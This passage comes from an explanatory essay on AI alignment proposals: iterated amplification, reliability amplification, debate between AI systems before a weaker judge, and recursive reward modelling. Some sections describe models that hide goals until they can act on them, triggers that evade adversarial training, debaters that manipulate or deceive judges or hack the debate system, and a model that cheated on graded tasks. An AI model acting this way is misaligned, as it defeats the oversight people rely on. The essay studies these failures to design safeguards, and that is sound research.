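His analogy was the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, where a person who knows no Chinese produces Chinese replies by following written rules. The person doesn't understand the conversation, so they can't use it to express a preference about where to eat. Similarly, if good people each carry out one small step of a huge computation that none of them understands, their goodness has no effect on the result.

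Yudkowsky asked Christiano to imagine agents who know arithmetic and are clever enough to learn algebra, but who each work for only one day. He saw no way for a large group of them to invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that depends on calculus, unless they blindly carried out the steps of a more intelligent program. That program might be misaligned, and the agents couldn't tell.

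Christiano replied that he wasn't assuming that aligned parts always make an aligned whole. He thought misalignment came from particular kinds of optimisation, meaning a search for whatever scores well by some standard. He wanted to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in ways that add none, and repeat. He agreed that a team of aligned agents could still start a harmful search. Yudkowsky's example was a program that looks for whatever wins the agents' approval and finds ways to manipulate them. Christiano accepted that amplification fails unless capability can grow without such searches, and he suggested looking for simple tasks where he and Yudkowsky would predict different results.

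Under this objection, one step of the induction argument holds only if the aligned person and aligned assistants also work together in a way that avoids harmful optimisation. The exchange produced no test for whether a given team meets this condition.

Yudkowsky also questioned the comparison with AlphaGo, which learns from games it has won or lost. He imagined a network that plays better Go the longer it runs, but only up to a point. Training a faster network to copy its outputs, and then running that one for longer, wouldn't get past that point, because nothing outside the network corrects how it evaluates moves. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he didn't consider this a serious limit, because he expected people with enough time to reach good enough answers to the questions they face.

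### Imitating a person imperfectly

Yudkowsky liked the proposal's use of imitation most. When developers reward a system for completing a task, they can usually check that it completed the task, but not that it did nothing else. His example was a program for solving a Rubik's cube. Anyone can confirm that it solves the cube, but it might also be manipulating the computer's memory to send out mobile-phone signals. An exact imitation of a person would avoid this problem, since its work would have only the properties of the person's work.

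He didn't think anyone could get such an imitation safely. Imitating something exactly can be harder than outperforming it. People are much more intelligent than pocket calculators, but they can't imitate one without pencil and paper. A machine that could imitate a person in every respect would need all of that person's abilities as well as its own, so developers would have to trust an extremely powerful system before the first round of amplification. An imitation that only looks convincing would be easier to build, but it might differ from the person in ways nobody can detect.

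Christiano agreed that perfect imitation wasn't plausible and said he didn't rely on it. He expected the distilled models to make many mistakes, and wanted to ensure that being less capable than the team didn't make them misaligned. This required two other things:

- Informed oversight: a more capable overseer examines a model's action and can tell if the model chose it for a harmful side effect. The overseer needs some access to the model's reasoning. For example, the model could share its internal parameters with a second model that explains its decisions.
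- Good behaviour in the worst case: researchers search for situations in which a model is likely to act badly, prove that it won't, or understand its inner workings well enough to see why it won't.

Amplification would provide the more capable overseer, since a person working with several copies of a model should notice more than a single copy could alone.

Yudkowsky also recalled a scheme in which developers would train a million different predictors of human behaviour, compare their predictions, and check the disagreements against real people to expose any dishonest predictor. Christiano had since become pessimistic about this kind of scheme. He agreed that making a system a million times slower was unacceptable, and thought that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be too much, because developers who ignored safety could then move far ahead.

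Christiano said that if someone convinced him that either informed oversight or reliable behaviour was impossible, he would largely accept that his approach was doomed. Yudkowsky concluded that the scheme couldn't produce a powerful aligned system unless its designers already had one, though he still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use. Christiano thought the difficulties were real but that other approaches would face most of them too. Neither could point to an experiment that settled whether the two requirements were achievable.

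### How small errors multiply

Even an honest team can fail through ordinary mistakes. If a task has *n* steps and each is independently right with probability *p*, then all the steps are right with probability *pⁿ*.

| Chance that one step is right | All of 10 steps right | All of 100 | All of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

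A system that averages one mistake per thousand steps will therefore complete a thousand steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. This assumes that every step matters and that nobody corrects mistakes. In the transit example, a small error in the estimate for one bus route would hardly affect the comparison, but in arithmetic or programming, one wrong step can make the whole result wrong. Under Ought's rule for judging arguments, wrongly rejecting a single step was also enough to reject a true claim. If judges pass a valid step 90% of the time, an argument with four valid steps passes only 66% of the time.

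Christiano proposed a remedy called reliability amplification, which uses several copies of a model to make a more reliable system. In the simplest version, three copies answer each question and the majority wins. If each copy is wrong with probability ε and their mistakes are independent, at least two of them are wrong with probability

$$3\varepsilon^2 - 2\varepsilon^3$$

With ε at one in a thousand, this is about three in a million, and the chance of completing all 1,000 steps correctly rises from 37% to 99.7%. The team needs three times as many calls to the model in each round, but the distilled model that learns from the votes is no slower than before.

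The weak point is the assumption that mistakes are independent, since copies of one model probably share many of them. If all three copies share a tenth of their mistakes, the chance of completing 1,000 steps falls to about 90%, and adding more copies barely helps because they would share those mistakes too. Voting also requires a way to tell whether two answers agree, which is easy for numbers but not for, say, assessments of a transit plan.

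Ought found a related problem with human judges. Its researchers had expected that combining several judgements would smooth out occasional errors, but the judges disagreed so much that the verdict depended on the method of combining their judgements. In the experiment by Saunders's collaborator, the distilled model did become more reliable than its team, but the errors there were random.

Because errors compound, the rounds must also remove mistakes at least as fast as they introduce them. Voting can do this for random mistakes. For mistakes that team members share, the team needs a different source of information, such as a person who notices the mistake, a calculation or an experiment.

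### Goals that a distilled model might learn

The most dangerous shared mistake would be a deliberate one. Distillation adjusts a model until its answers match the team's, but this doesn't determine why the model gives them. One model might be trying to answer as the team would. Another might have a different goal and give the same answers because it expects developers to change or discard it otherwise. The two would look identical in training and differ only when the second had a chance to pursue its goal. If developers ran many copies of the second model, all of them might do so at the same time, and a vote between them would not prevent it.

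Christiano called systems of this kind "optimisation daemons". Training searches through a vast number of possible models for one that performs well, and a model that plans towards a goal of its own may perform very well. Such a model could therefore arise even if the training data were flawless and the team completely aligned.

Defenders of amplification reply that developers never have to control an extremely powerful system with only their own judgement, because in each round they have an aligned model nearly as capable as the new one. Shlegeris guessed that Yudkowsky would answer that developers need a powerful learning method to produce even a fairly unintelligent aligned model, and that such a method could already produce a model with harmful goals. The induction would then fail at its first step, before developers had an aligned model to help them.

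The proposed answer was adversarial training with an amplified overseer:

1. An adversary, which can be another model or the team itself, looks for inputs that might make the new model behave badly.
2. The new model responds to those inputs.
3. The overseer, helped by copies of the previous model and by information about the new model's inner workings, judges whether the responses are acceptable.
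4. Training penalises the unacceptable ones, and the adversary searches again.

Ordinary training rarely penalises behaviour that occurs once in a million cases, so the adversary makes such cases common during training. The overseer has to be amplified because a person alone might not recognise a harmful action by a very capable model.

In one more detailed version, the adversary predicts how wrong the model's answer to each subquestion will be. The model answers the subquestions that look safe, and the team splits the doubtful ones further. This directs human effort to the model's weak points. But it can only correct errors that the team's own answers would expose, so it still needs an overseer who can recognise bad behaviour.

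An adversary also has to produce the input that triggers the behaviour. Suppose a model will act badly only when it sees the prime factors of a particular huge number. The adversary can't work out the factors, so the model behaves well throughout training. This is one reason Christiano also wanted proofs about a model's behaviour and ways to read its inner workings. Either could in principle reveal the problem without the triggering input.

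In Anthropic's August 2026 experiment, the model cheated on graded tasks but usually refused harmful requests elsewhere, which makes the worry more concrete. The model learned from rewards rather than by imitating a team, so the experiment isn't evidence that distillation creates hidden goals, but it does show the kind of pattern an adversary would have to find.

Any method that trains powerful models faces this problem, so it is no reason to prefer another method to amplification. But it places a heavy demand on amplification, which uses each model to train and check the next. If one distilled model had a hidden goal and passed its tests, copies of it would help the overseer judge every later model.

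## Debate: two AI systems argue before a weaker judge

Iterated amplification relies on a person to think of the subquestions that would expose a mistake. In the debate game that Irving and colleagues proposed, two AI systems instead search for each other's mistakes, because exposing them is how a system wins over the judge.

In the Future of Life Institute interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving described how he arrived at the idea. He had considered giving a question-answering system a second module to explain its answers. But people might not understand the explanations either, so a third module would have to explain those, and he could see no end to the series. AlphaGo gave him the idea of making the modules compete instead. If the second module looks for flaws in the answer and the third looks for flaws in the criticism, they are playing a zero-sum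 game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and machine learning had just become very good at such games.

### The rules and the central claim

The simplest version has two agents, usually called Alice and Bob, and five rules:

1. Both agents see the question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
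4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which agent won.
5. The game is zero-sum, so each agent tries to make its own victory as likely as possible.

The judge also needs instructions, such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The debate is mainly for training. Afterwards, a user can ask a question and take the first answer without running the rest of the debate, because an agent that expects an attack should open with the answer it can best defend. For an important question, the user could also have the agents play many debates, or judge a few in person.

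Unlike in a school debate, nobody assigns the agents a side, so both can argue for the truth. An agent can also win by refuting just one of its opponent's points, whereas competitive debaters lose marks for every argument they leave unanswered. This rule keeps the debate short, but judges may find it unnatural. If Bob makes one moving point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge may still want to side with Bob.

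The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a liar will usually lose to an honest opponent, and training that rewards winning will favour honesty. Irving and colleagues hoped that three other things would then follow:

- In every Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone, both agents tell the truth as convincingly as they can.
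- Agents can get close to such an equilibrium by playing against themselves.
- The resulting agents are about as capable as agents trained without any safety measures.

They treated the central claim as something to test in each setting, since it could hold for some questions and fail for others.

### Why one line of argument can be enough

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the judge now leans towards her. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply that could change the judge's mind again, she resigns and Bob wins.

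The judge might have felt certain after the second statement and again after the third, but would have been missing something both times. The debate therefore ends when an agent gives up, rather than when the judge feels sure.

The debate leaves out relevant points, such as Bali's beaches and Alaska's pleasant summers. A complete case for Bali would cover every argument, every reply to it and every reply to those replies, which together form a huge tree. If each statement had ten plausible replies, a debate of six statements could go a million ways. The judge sees only the one that Alice and Bob choose. At each turn, Alice attacks what she considers the weakest part of Bob's case, so if her best attack fails, the attacks she passed over would probably have failed too. For the same reason, a single game of Go between two strong players is good evidence about the best opening move.

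Alice isn't allowed to change her answer. If she had responded to Bali by suggesting Hawaii, she would have lost, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. This rule gives Alice a reason to start with the best destination she knows, since Bob will win if he can name a better one. If both agents play perfectly, a judge who can compare any two destinations therefore needs only two statements to find the best of thousands.

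### P, NP and PSPACE

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them, to find out how far this could go in principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes the class P as the problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial, such as *n*², where *n* is the length of the input. For an input of length 100, *n*² is 10,000 steps, while an exponential such as 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, too many for any computer to carry out. Testing whether a number is prime is in P.

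NP contains the problems where a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, such as a route through a network, even if finding one might take much longer.

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. According to course slides from the University of Washington, this is less restrictive than a limit on time because a computer can reuse memory but not time. For example, a program can try every possible solution in turn, erasing its work on each before starting the next. PSPACE therefore includes everything in P and NP. Most researchers believe the three classes are different, though nobody has proved it.

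Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with *H*, a program that runs in polynomial time and gives a verdict of true or false. The problems that *H* can settle depend on how many statements it hears first:

| Statements | Formula | Class of problems | Comparable training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | P | Supervised learning |
| One | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | Reinforcement learning |
| Two | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | Games with two rounds |
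| *n* | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, …) | ΣₙP | Games with *n* rounds |
| A polynomial number | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, …) | PSPACE | Games of variable length |

The symbols ∃ and ∀ are quantifiers, meaning "there is" and "for every". In the second row, Alice wins if there is a statement *x*, such as a route, that *H* accepts. In the third row, Bob can reply, so Alice needs an *x* that *H* accepts for every reply *y*. Each extra statement adds another quantifier. Thorstensen describes chess the same way in *PSPACE-completeness*: White needs a move such that for every reply by Black, White can still win, and so on to the end of the game.

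Two formulas from a University of Toronto handout show how a formula's truth can depend on who wins a game. In each, Bob sets *x* to true or false, and then Alice sets *y*. The first is "for every *x* there is a *y* such that *x* or *y* is true". Alice always wins by making *y* true, so the formula is true. The second is "for every *x* there is a *y* such that both are true". If Bob makes *x* false, Alice can't win, so the formula is false.

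Computer scientists already knew that every problem in PSPACE can be rewritten as a formula with a polynomial number of alternating quantifiers. Such a formula is a debate in which one player chooses the values after each ∃ and the other chooses those after each ∀. This gives the paper's theorem that, for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which perfect play, with polynomially many statements, leads to the right answer. Without debaters, the same kind of judge could only solve problems in P, or check solutions to problems in NP.

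### Counting primes up to 100

Counting the primes below a very large number is a problem in PSPACE. A judge can test any single number quickly but can't test them all. In the debate, Alice states how many primes are in the whole range and in each half. Bob says which half she got wrong, Alice splits that half in two, and they continue until only one number is left.

There are 25 primes up to 100, with 15 of them up to 50 and 10 above. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26:

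| Range | Alice's claim | How she splits it | True numbers | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 15 in 1–50, 11 in 51–100 | 15 and 10 | 51–100 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 6 in 51–75, 5 in 76–100 | 6 and 4 | 76–100 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 2 in 76–88, 3 in 89–100 | 2 and 2 | 89–100 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 in 89–94, 1 in 95–100 | 1 and 1 | 89–94 |
| 89–94 | 2 | 2 in 89–91, 0 in 92–94 | 1 and 0 | 89–91 |
| 89–91 | 2 | 1 in 89–90, 1 at 91 | 1 and 0 | 91 |

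Alice is now committed to the claim that 91 is prime. The judge finds that 91 = 7 × 13, and Bob wins.

Putting the extra prime somewhere else wouldn't have saved Alice. Her two numbers have to add up to the total she has already given, or the judge will notice. If that total is wrong, at least one of the two numbers must be wrong too, and with every split the false claim covers a smaller range. If Alice had said 25, she could have given the true number for every range, and Bob would have lost whichever one he challenged.

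The judge did six additions and tested one number instead of a hundred. The difference grows quickly with the size of the problem. For the numbers up to about a billion, 30 splits and one test replace a billion tests.

The same method can check a long computer simulation. Alice gives the result at the end and halfway through, Bob says which half contains the error, and they keep halving until they disagree about a single step. This fails if the simulation involves chance, because Alice could choose the random events so that each step looked plausible but the final result was extremely unlikely. Irving and colleagues left open the problem of finding a natural way to debate such simulations.

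### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake. In the example, a judge who thought 91 was prime would have given Alice the win. Irving and colleagues said that better theory should address both assumptions.

The other, equally demanding assumption is that Bob knows how many primes each half contains, since otherwise he can't tell which half is wrong. If he guessed, he would have to be right six times in a row, a 1 in 64 chance. For numbers with *n* binary digits, the best counting method that the paper cites takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps. With 200 binary digits, Bob needs about 10³⁰ steps, while the judge needs only about 200 additions and one test. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) later described debates in which the honest side has the advantage even with limited computing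 time.

Irving gave a simpler example in the interview. Suppose Bob claims there are no black swans when exactly one exists. Alice can refute him by pointing to it, but if she can't find it, Bob wins with a false claim. A judge who sees no counterexample can't tell whether none exists or Alice is too weak to find one.

Irving and colleagues therefore wanted judges to reward agents for admitting ignorance, as long as the agents can justify it. In the holiday debate, Alice could say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. To beat her, Bob would have to show an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska offsets. If an agent could win any debate this way, debate would be useless, but developers would notice. They would find it harder to notice when an agent should have admitted ignorance but its opponent failed to show this.

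Under the theorem, researchers can also design the judge to suit the problem, which they can't do with people. Irving and colleagues called the argument an analogy and didn't expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They concluded only that a weak judge doesn't in principle have to limit what AI systems can learn.

Some easy questions turn out to be awkward to debate. If Alice claims that the average person is 1.6 metres tall and Bob disagrees, they would have to split the world's population in half about 33 times to reach one person. Irving said it would be embarrassing for a safety method to struggle with a question like this. His solution was to choose a person at random and penalise Alice by the square of the difference between that person's height *h* and her claim *a*. On average, the penalty is

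$$\mathbb{E}[(h-a)^2] = \text{Var}(h) + (\bar{h} - a)^2$$

The first term measures how much heights vary, which Alice can't affect. The second is smallest when *a* equals the true average, *h̄*, so honesty is her best strategy and the debate ends almost immediately. Irving had no such solution for vaguer statistical judgements, such as a feeling, based on years of weather data, that it will rain tomorrow.

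### A debate about handwritten digits

Language models in 2018 were too weak for a real debate, so the researchers used images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The debaters saw a whole image, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only a few pixels. The researchers had trained the judge in advance on randomly chosen pixels from the digit, excluding the black background. It named the right digit in 59.4% of test images with six pixels and 48.2% with four.

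The game went as follows:

1. The honest player named the true digit, and the liar named a different one.
2. They took turns revealing one pixel each, until the judge had seen four or six.
3. The judge chose whichever of the two named digits fitted the pixels better.

Neither player could lie about a pixel, but the liar could choose misleading ones. In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, the liar claimed that a 5 was a 6 and revealed pixels along the lower curve, which the two digits share. The honest player won by revealing pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have no stroke.

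| Pixels | First to move | Random pixels | Debate, liar can change its claim | Debate, liar commits to a claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | Honest player | 48.2% | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| Four | Liar | 48.2% | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| Four | Average | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| Six | Honest player | 59.4% | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| Six | Liar | 59.4% | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| Six | Average | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The debate columns show how often the honest player won. The comparison with random pixels is fair, even though the judge chose between two digits in each debate rather than among ten. The players debated each image once for each of the nine possible lies, and the honest player won the image only if the true digit beat all nine.

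Requiring the liar to commit to one digit made a large difference. Without that rule, any wrong digit counted as a win for the liar, so it could start by making a 4 look like a 9 and switch to a 7 if that became easier. Debate then barely improved on random pixels with four pixels and the honest player moving first. The liar did worse with four pixels when it had to commit than with six when it could change its claim. Moving second also helped, since the second player could respond to what the first had revealed.

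Most of the lies that still fooled the judge claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9, for example by calling a 5 an 8 or a 4 a 9. This may be a side effect of the rule against revealing black pixels, which kept the honest player from disproving an 8 by showing a black pixel where an 8 would have a line.

The debaters did not learn to play. For each move, a tree search tried 10,000 continuations and used the judge's own network to see who would win. The results therefore approximate perfect play by debaters who know exactly how the judge will react. They support the central claim for this game, but don't show that training would produce honest debaters. Kovařík did use debate to train an image classifier in 2019, according to *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*

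The game also favours honesty in a way that a written debate might not. An image of a 5 contains more pixels that fit a 5 than a 6, and every pixel the judge sees is real, whereas a liar in a written debate can invent evidence. Researchers tested debates about texts only later, when language models had improved.

### Debates between people

The researchers also built a website where people could play a game with more room for lying. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and a judge who can't see it has to decide which it is. The debaters can say anything, but each can reveal one pixel, and that pixel is always genuine.

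Suppose the photograph shows a cat. Alice says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says that it's a blade of grass. Alice replies that if it were grass, there would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob has to explain that too, and each new lie has to fit everything he has already said. Eventually they disagree about the colour of a particular pixel, and Alice reveals it. Bob can also use his own pixel to disprove a false claim by Alice. If he doesn't, the judge can assume that she is telling the truth.

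When people at OpenAI played this informally, the honest player usually won. They normally had to limit how fast the judge could ask questions to give the liar a fair chance, because inventing a detailed lie takes time. An AI system might not need that time, so this part of the honest player's advantage may not carry over to AI debaters.

Irving had a less encouraging experience when he debated a question in his own field, whether quantum computers can quickly solve every problem in NP. He argued the honest side before a judge who had some background but didn't know the subject. In principle, the honest player can ask the opponent for an algorithm that does this, then look for the mistake in the one the opponent makes up. But the judge misunderstood Irving's framing of the question. The debaters didn't notice, and the misunderstanding made the honest case look harder to defend than it was.

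Irving concluded that judges should probably be able to ask questions during a debate, so that the debaters know what the judge is thinking. A dishonest debater could use the same knowledge to exploit the judge's biases. He thought experiments should give the debaters as much information as possible anyway, because a method that is safe only while the debaters know little about the judge may fail with very capable debaters.

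### Books, actions and human time

Real tasks often involve more material than a judge can read, so the debaters show the judge only the parts that matter, as with the pixels. In Irving's example, each agent writes a 300-page book on ethics, and they debate which is better. If Bob has hidden a harmful argument in the middle of his, Alice only has to point to that passage. The best way to win is therefore to write a good book, and a single debate is enough to judge the whole book. The judge must be able to trust the quotations, because debate is not useful for settling facts that always stay hidden, such as how an unseen coin landed.

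For a system that acts in the world, such as a robot, the agents would debate each action. After training, developers could skip the arguments and use the agents' first answers, which would be much faster.

Because people can't judge every training debate, a reward model would judge most of them. Irving and colleagues expected this model to need less ability than the debaters, because judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one. Irving was less sure in the interview. If the reward model needed human-level judgement, developers would face the original alignment problem again, because they would have to align the judge before they could train the debaters. He hoped a weaker model could check whether one statement follows from another, but considered the problem important and unsolved.

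### Biased judges

Irving and colleagues devoted much of the paper to ways debate might fail. In 2019 Irving said his most important concern was that people have biases and contradictory values. For example, people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. If Alice opens with a false statement that the judge already accepts, Bob may not be able to refute it. His argument might rest on a premise that both agents know to be true but the judge rejects.

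The paper's theoretical reply is that above some level of judging ability, debate is limited only by the debaters. But the theorem can't tell anyone where that level is for people, or whether people reach it. The practical replies are to

- take a majority vote of several judges;
- give more weight to people who do well on tests of judgement;
- train judges, or change their instructions, since people do better on some science tests when the questions ask what is known rather than what they believe;
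- find out which kinds of question people judge badly, and not rely on debate for those.

A majority vote won't correct a bias that most people share. In Ought's experiment with film reviews, judges tended to believe even the claims that experts had deliberately made false. The last suggestion is the most cautious, but it would exclude the questions people most need help with.

The debaters could also weaken or strengthen the judge's biases. Irving mentioned an experiment in which employers received pairs of identical CVs, one with a white-sounding name and one with a black-sounding name, and called back the applicants with white-sounding names more often. One debater could warn the judge to ignore the name, while the other subtly used it to make the applicant seem worse. This makes a good test because researchers know that the name shouldn't matter, even if they don't know how good the CV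 is. Debate would fail the test if the second debater won.

Even an unbiased judge might not understand the argument. Irving and colleagues imagined a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics that the judge has never studied. Alice, the debater who disputes the proof, has to say where the first mistake is, so she can't keep changing her objection. The debate narrows to a single step, and the judge may be able to check its logic without knowing the terms. For instance, if both agents agree that every glorp has exactly one blick and that there is only one glorp, anyone can see that there is only one blick. Irving and colleagues expected readers to remain uneasy, and asked whether an agent could sneak in a flawed step that its opponent would miss. Barnes and Christiano later identified arguments in which neither debater can find the faulty step.

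Many good arguments also combine several pieces of weak evidence, and Bob could win by attacking any one of them. The paper suggests that Alice should state how confident she is in each piece, so Bob can attack it only if she has overstated her confidence in it. This helps, but even a careful Alice will be overconfident about some points, and Bob can pick the worst one. Irving and colleagues said debates of this kind would need experiments, because people often struggle to judge arguments about probability.

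### Unstable training

Even if honesty is the best strategy, training might not find it or might not stay there. The paper describes a possible cycle:

1. Both agents learn to be honest and to point out lies.
2. With no lies left to point out, they forget how to do it.
3. One of them starts lying again and wins for a while.

Developers can make this less likely by also training each agent against earlier versions of its opponent, some of which still lie. The original AlphaGo trained against a pool of earlier copies of itself, but its successors did not. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that no theory explained why self-play should settle on the best strategy. They were optimistic mainly because it had worked in Go, chess and other games, which, unlike debate, have fixed rules for who wins.

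No real agent plays perfectly, so the behaviour of good but imperfect debaters matters too. The researchers hoped that such agents would sometimes overlook an argument but wouldn't deliberately mislead the judge, and called this hope "far from a solid argument". An agent that expects to lose has little reason to avoid risks, just as a Go player who is behind might start a large fight. It might search for a subtle but valid argument, or it might lie. The judge could discourage such gambles by giving a score between −1 and 1 instead of naming a winner, so that a heavy loss scores lower than a narrow one, but this would make the judge's task harder.

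Speaking first or second might also give one agent an advantage, as in the MNIST game. Developers can measure this advantage and correct for it, for example by having the agents speak at the same time or by running each debate twice, once in each order.

### Training systems to be convincing

The paper's last worry, under the heading "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!", is that an agent that wins by persuading people might become very good at deceiving them.

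"AI safety via debate" considers rewarding both agents whenever both are honest, but suggests this would make things worse. Nobody has an independent measure of honesty, so the agents could tell the same consistent lies and both collect the reward. Debate works only if each agent gains by exposing the other's lies.

They also replied that deception isn't unique to debate, since ordinary reinforcement learning can teach agents to fool their reward functions. The 2024 experiments in which RLHF taught models to mislead evaluators support this, but they only show that the alternative is risky too. Debate is safer only if the opponent exposes deception more reliably than training encourages it.

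An extremely capable agent might manipulate the judge into doing something dangerous, rather than just mislead them with arguments. Irving and colleagues thought that one short sentence was unlikely to be enough to do this, so if every statement has to be short, Bob has time to warn the judge. But Bob has to notice the manipulation, explain it and convince the judge before it works. He would have the same difficulty if Alice tried to hack the computer running the debate so that both agents always won, and he would have less reason to object.

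The paper suggests that part of the solution may be to give each agent access to the other's activations, the numbers that a neural network computes as it produces an answer. Bob could then easily discover that Alice was lying on purpose, but would still have to prove it to the judge. Irving wanted tools that would let Bob point to a particular thought of Alice's and show the judge what it meant. Without them, either agent could accuse the other of bad intentions, and the judge would have no way to check.

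## How the three proposals were meant to fit together

The researchers who developed amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling knew one another's work well. Christiano co-wrote the papers on amplification and debate, Leike commented on early versions of debate, and Christiano commented on DeepMind's reward modelling agenda. But they did not fully agree on whether the three proposals were distinct or were versions of the same one.

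### Who derived what from whom

Amplification came first, in Christiano's posts from 2014 onwards. Irving and colleagues write that they found debate "while trying to better understand amplification". In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving said he had worried that splitting questions would waste so much effort that developers would choose unsafe methods instead. AlphaGo made him more optimistic, because its training had benefited from a comparable search.

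In 2015, Christiano had already seen a use for debates. If a mistake lies deep in a tree of subquestions, amplification may never train on the branch that contains it, but a debater trying to win could steer the debate towards the mistake.

The origin of recursive reward modelling is less clear. Leike and colleagues describe it as an instance of iterated amplification that uses reward modelling instead of imitation or supervised learning. They also credit Irving and colleagues with the analogy to complexity theory. They had therefore seen the resemblance by the time they published, but they may not have started from amplification.

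### The November 2018 exchange

In the comments under Vika's post announcing DeepMind's agenda, Wei Dai pointed out that Christiano had already proposed applying reward modelling recursively, and asked whether DeepMind's plan was a subset of Christiano's. He was glad that more people would work on the idea, but disappointed that DeepMind probably wouldn't produce a separate approach that might succeed even if Christiano's failed.

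Leike replied that he was "not entirely sure". While developing their method, his team had thought of amplification as something quite different, which they call "imitating expert reasoning" in their paper. Their example is estimating how many pineapples there are in Denmark. An expert might ask how many people live there, how many pineapples each eats in a year and how long pineapples stay in storage. If six million people each ate two a year and each pineapple spent two weeks in storage, there would be about 460,000 at any time. A model would learn to reason this way. In recursive reward modelling, by contrast, the user only has to evaluate the result.

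Leike and colleagues thought that imitating an expert's reasoning might produce systems that are easier to understand and trust, but might not compete economically with their own method. By the time of the exchange, Leike had come to see amplification as a much broader framework. He counted debate, recursive reward modelling and even AlphaGo as examples, and said it wasn't obvious to him what fell outside it.

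Christiano's narrower definition required an amplification step and a distillation step, with the output of each feeding into the other. Recursive reward modelling fits this definition, though he understood that DeepMind had "arrived at [it] mostly independently". Debate doesn't obviously fit. Factored cognition could provide the amplification step, but people might also study it for other purposes.

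He said he had introduced the concept mainly as a tool for analysis, not to claim credit for every method of this kind. He expected researchers to arrive at such methods even if they never read his work, as AlphaGo Zero and expert iteration suggested. The framework appealed to him because it divided alignment into two problems that each looked easier, although he expected almost all the difficulty to lie in one of them.

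Nobody in the thread disputed Dai's point that Christiano had proposed the recursion earlier. DeepMind mostly added detail. Its paper sets out what could go wrong with reward modelling, lists possible remedies and suggests experiments that researchers could start immediately.

### Matching the parts

Irving and colleagues divide amplification into three modules to compare it with debate. Christiano's team had treated the second and third modules as a single model that imitates the human expert.

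| Job | Amplification | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | Answerer | One debater |
| Find what needs checking | Questioner, which imitates a person's subquestions | The opposing debater |
| Reach a conclusion | Checker, which combines the answers to the subquestions | The judge |

Irving described a debate as a single path through amplification's tree of subquestions. Suppose a question splits into three subquestions. In amplification, copies of the model answer all three and the person combines the results. In a debate, the opponent picks the answer most likely to be false, and the argument continues from there. If a strong enough opponent can't find a false answer anywhere, all the answers in the tree should be correct.

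Complexity theory makes the comparison more precise. Debate with perfect play can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. This class has two standard descriptions, one using games between two opponents and the other using recursion, in which a procedure calls itself on smaller versions of the same problem. The length of the game or the depth of the recursion can also grow only polynomially.

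Counting the primes up to 100 shows how the two descriptions are related. A recursive program splits the range in half, counts the primes in each half the same way, and adds the results. It tests all 100 numbers and does 99 additions, but it can reuse the same memory. The debate about the same count followed only one branch of this tree of splits, and the judge tested a single number after the sixth split.

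The conversion also works in the other direction. A program can find out who wins a game with perfect play by trying each move and checking whether the opponent has a winning reply, which is the same question about a shorter game. Irving and colleagues therefore expected debate and amplification to have similar capabilities in theory. The argument assumes perfect debaters or perfect copies, so it doesn't show that either method would be easy to train.

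### Where the likeness fails

Amplification gives the model a target answer for each question, including the subquestions, while debate gives it one verdict on the whole game. A debater that loses after making six statements has to learn over many games which kind of statement caused the loss.

Christiano and colleagues consider the largest difference to be that in amplification, an independent copy of the model with no side to defend answers each subquestion, while in a debate the answer comes from a debater already committed to a position. A copy that estimates the cost of a tunnel has no reason to favour the tunnel, but it also has no particular reason to look for costs that someone has left out.

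In basic amplification, a person has to think of the right subquestions. In Irving's example of biased CV screening, if nobody thinks to ask about the applicant's name, the bias can enter at every level of the tree of subquestions. He thought debate would be easier on people because an opponent could point out such omissions, and he wasn't confident that training could teach people to split questions reliably without leaving anything out.

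Debate can also be much shorter than amplification. In the holiday example, perfect debaters need only two statements, however many destinations there are. With 1,024 destinations, amplification by paired comparisons needs ten levels and 1,023 comparisons. Irving expected that a person using amplification might instead start by asking how to choose a holiday well, and perhaps then how to choose a method for that. He preferred to let people reason about Bali and Alaska directly. Debate's advantage depends on strong debaters, since a weak Bob might not know of the better destination.

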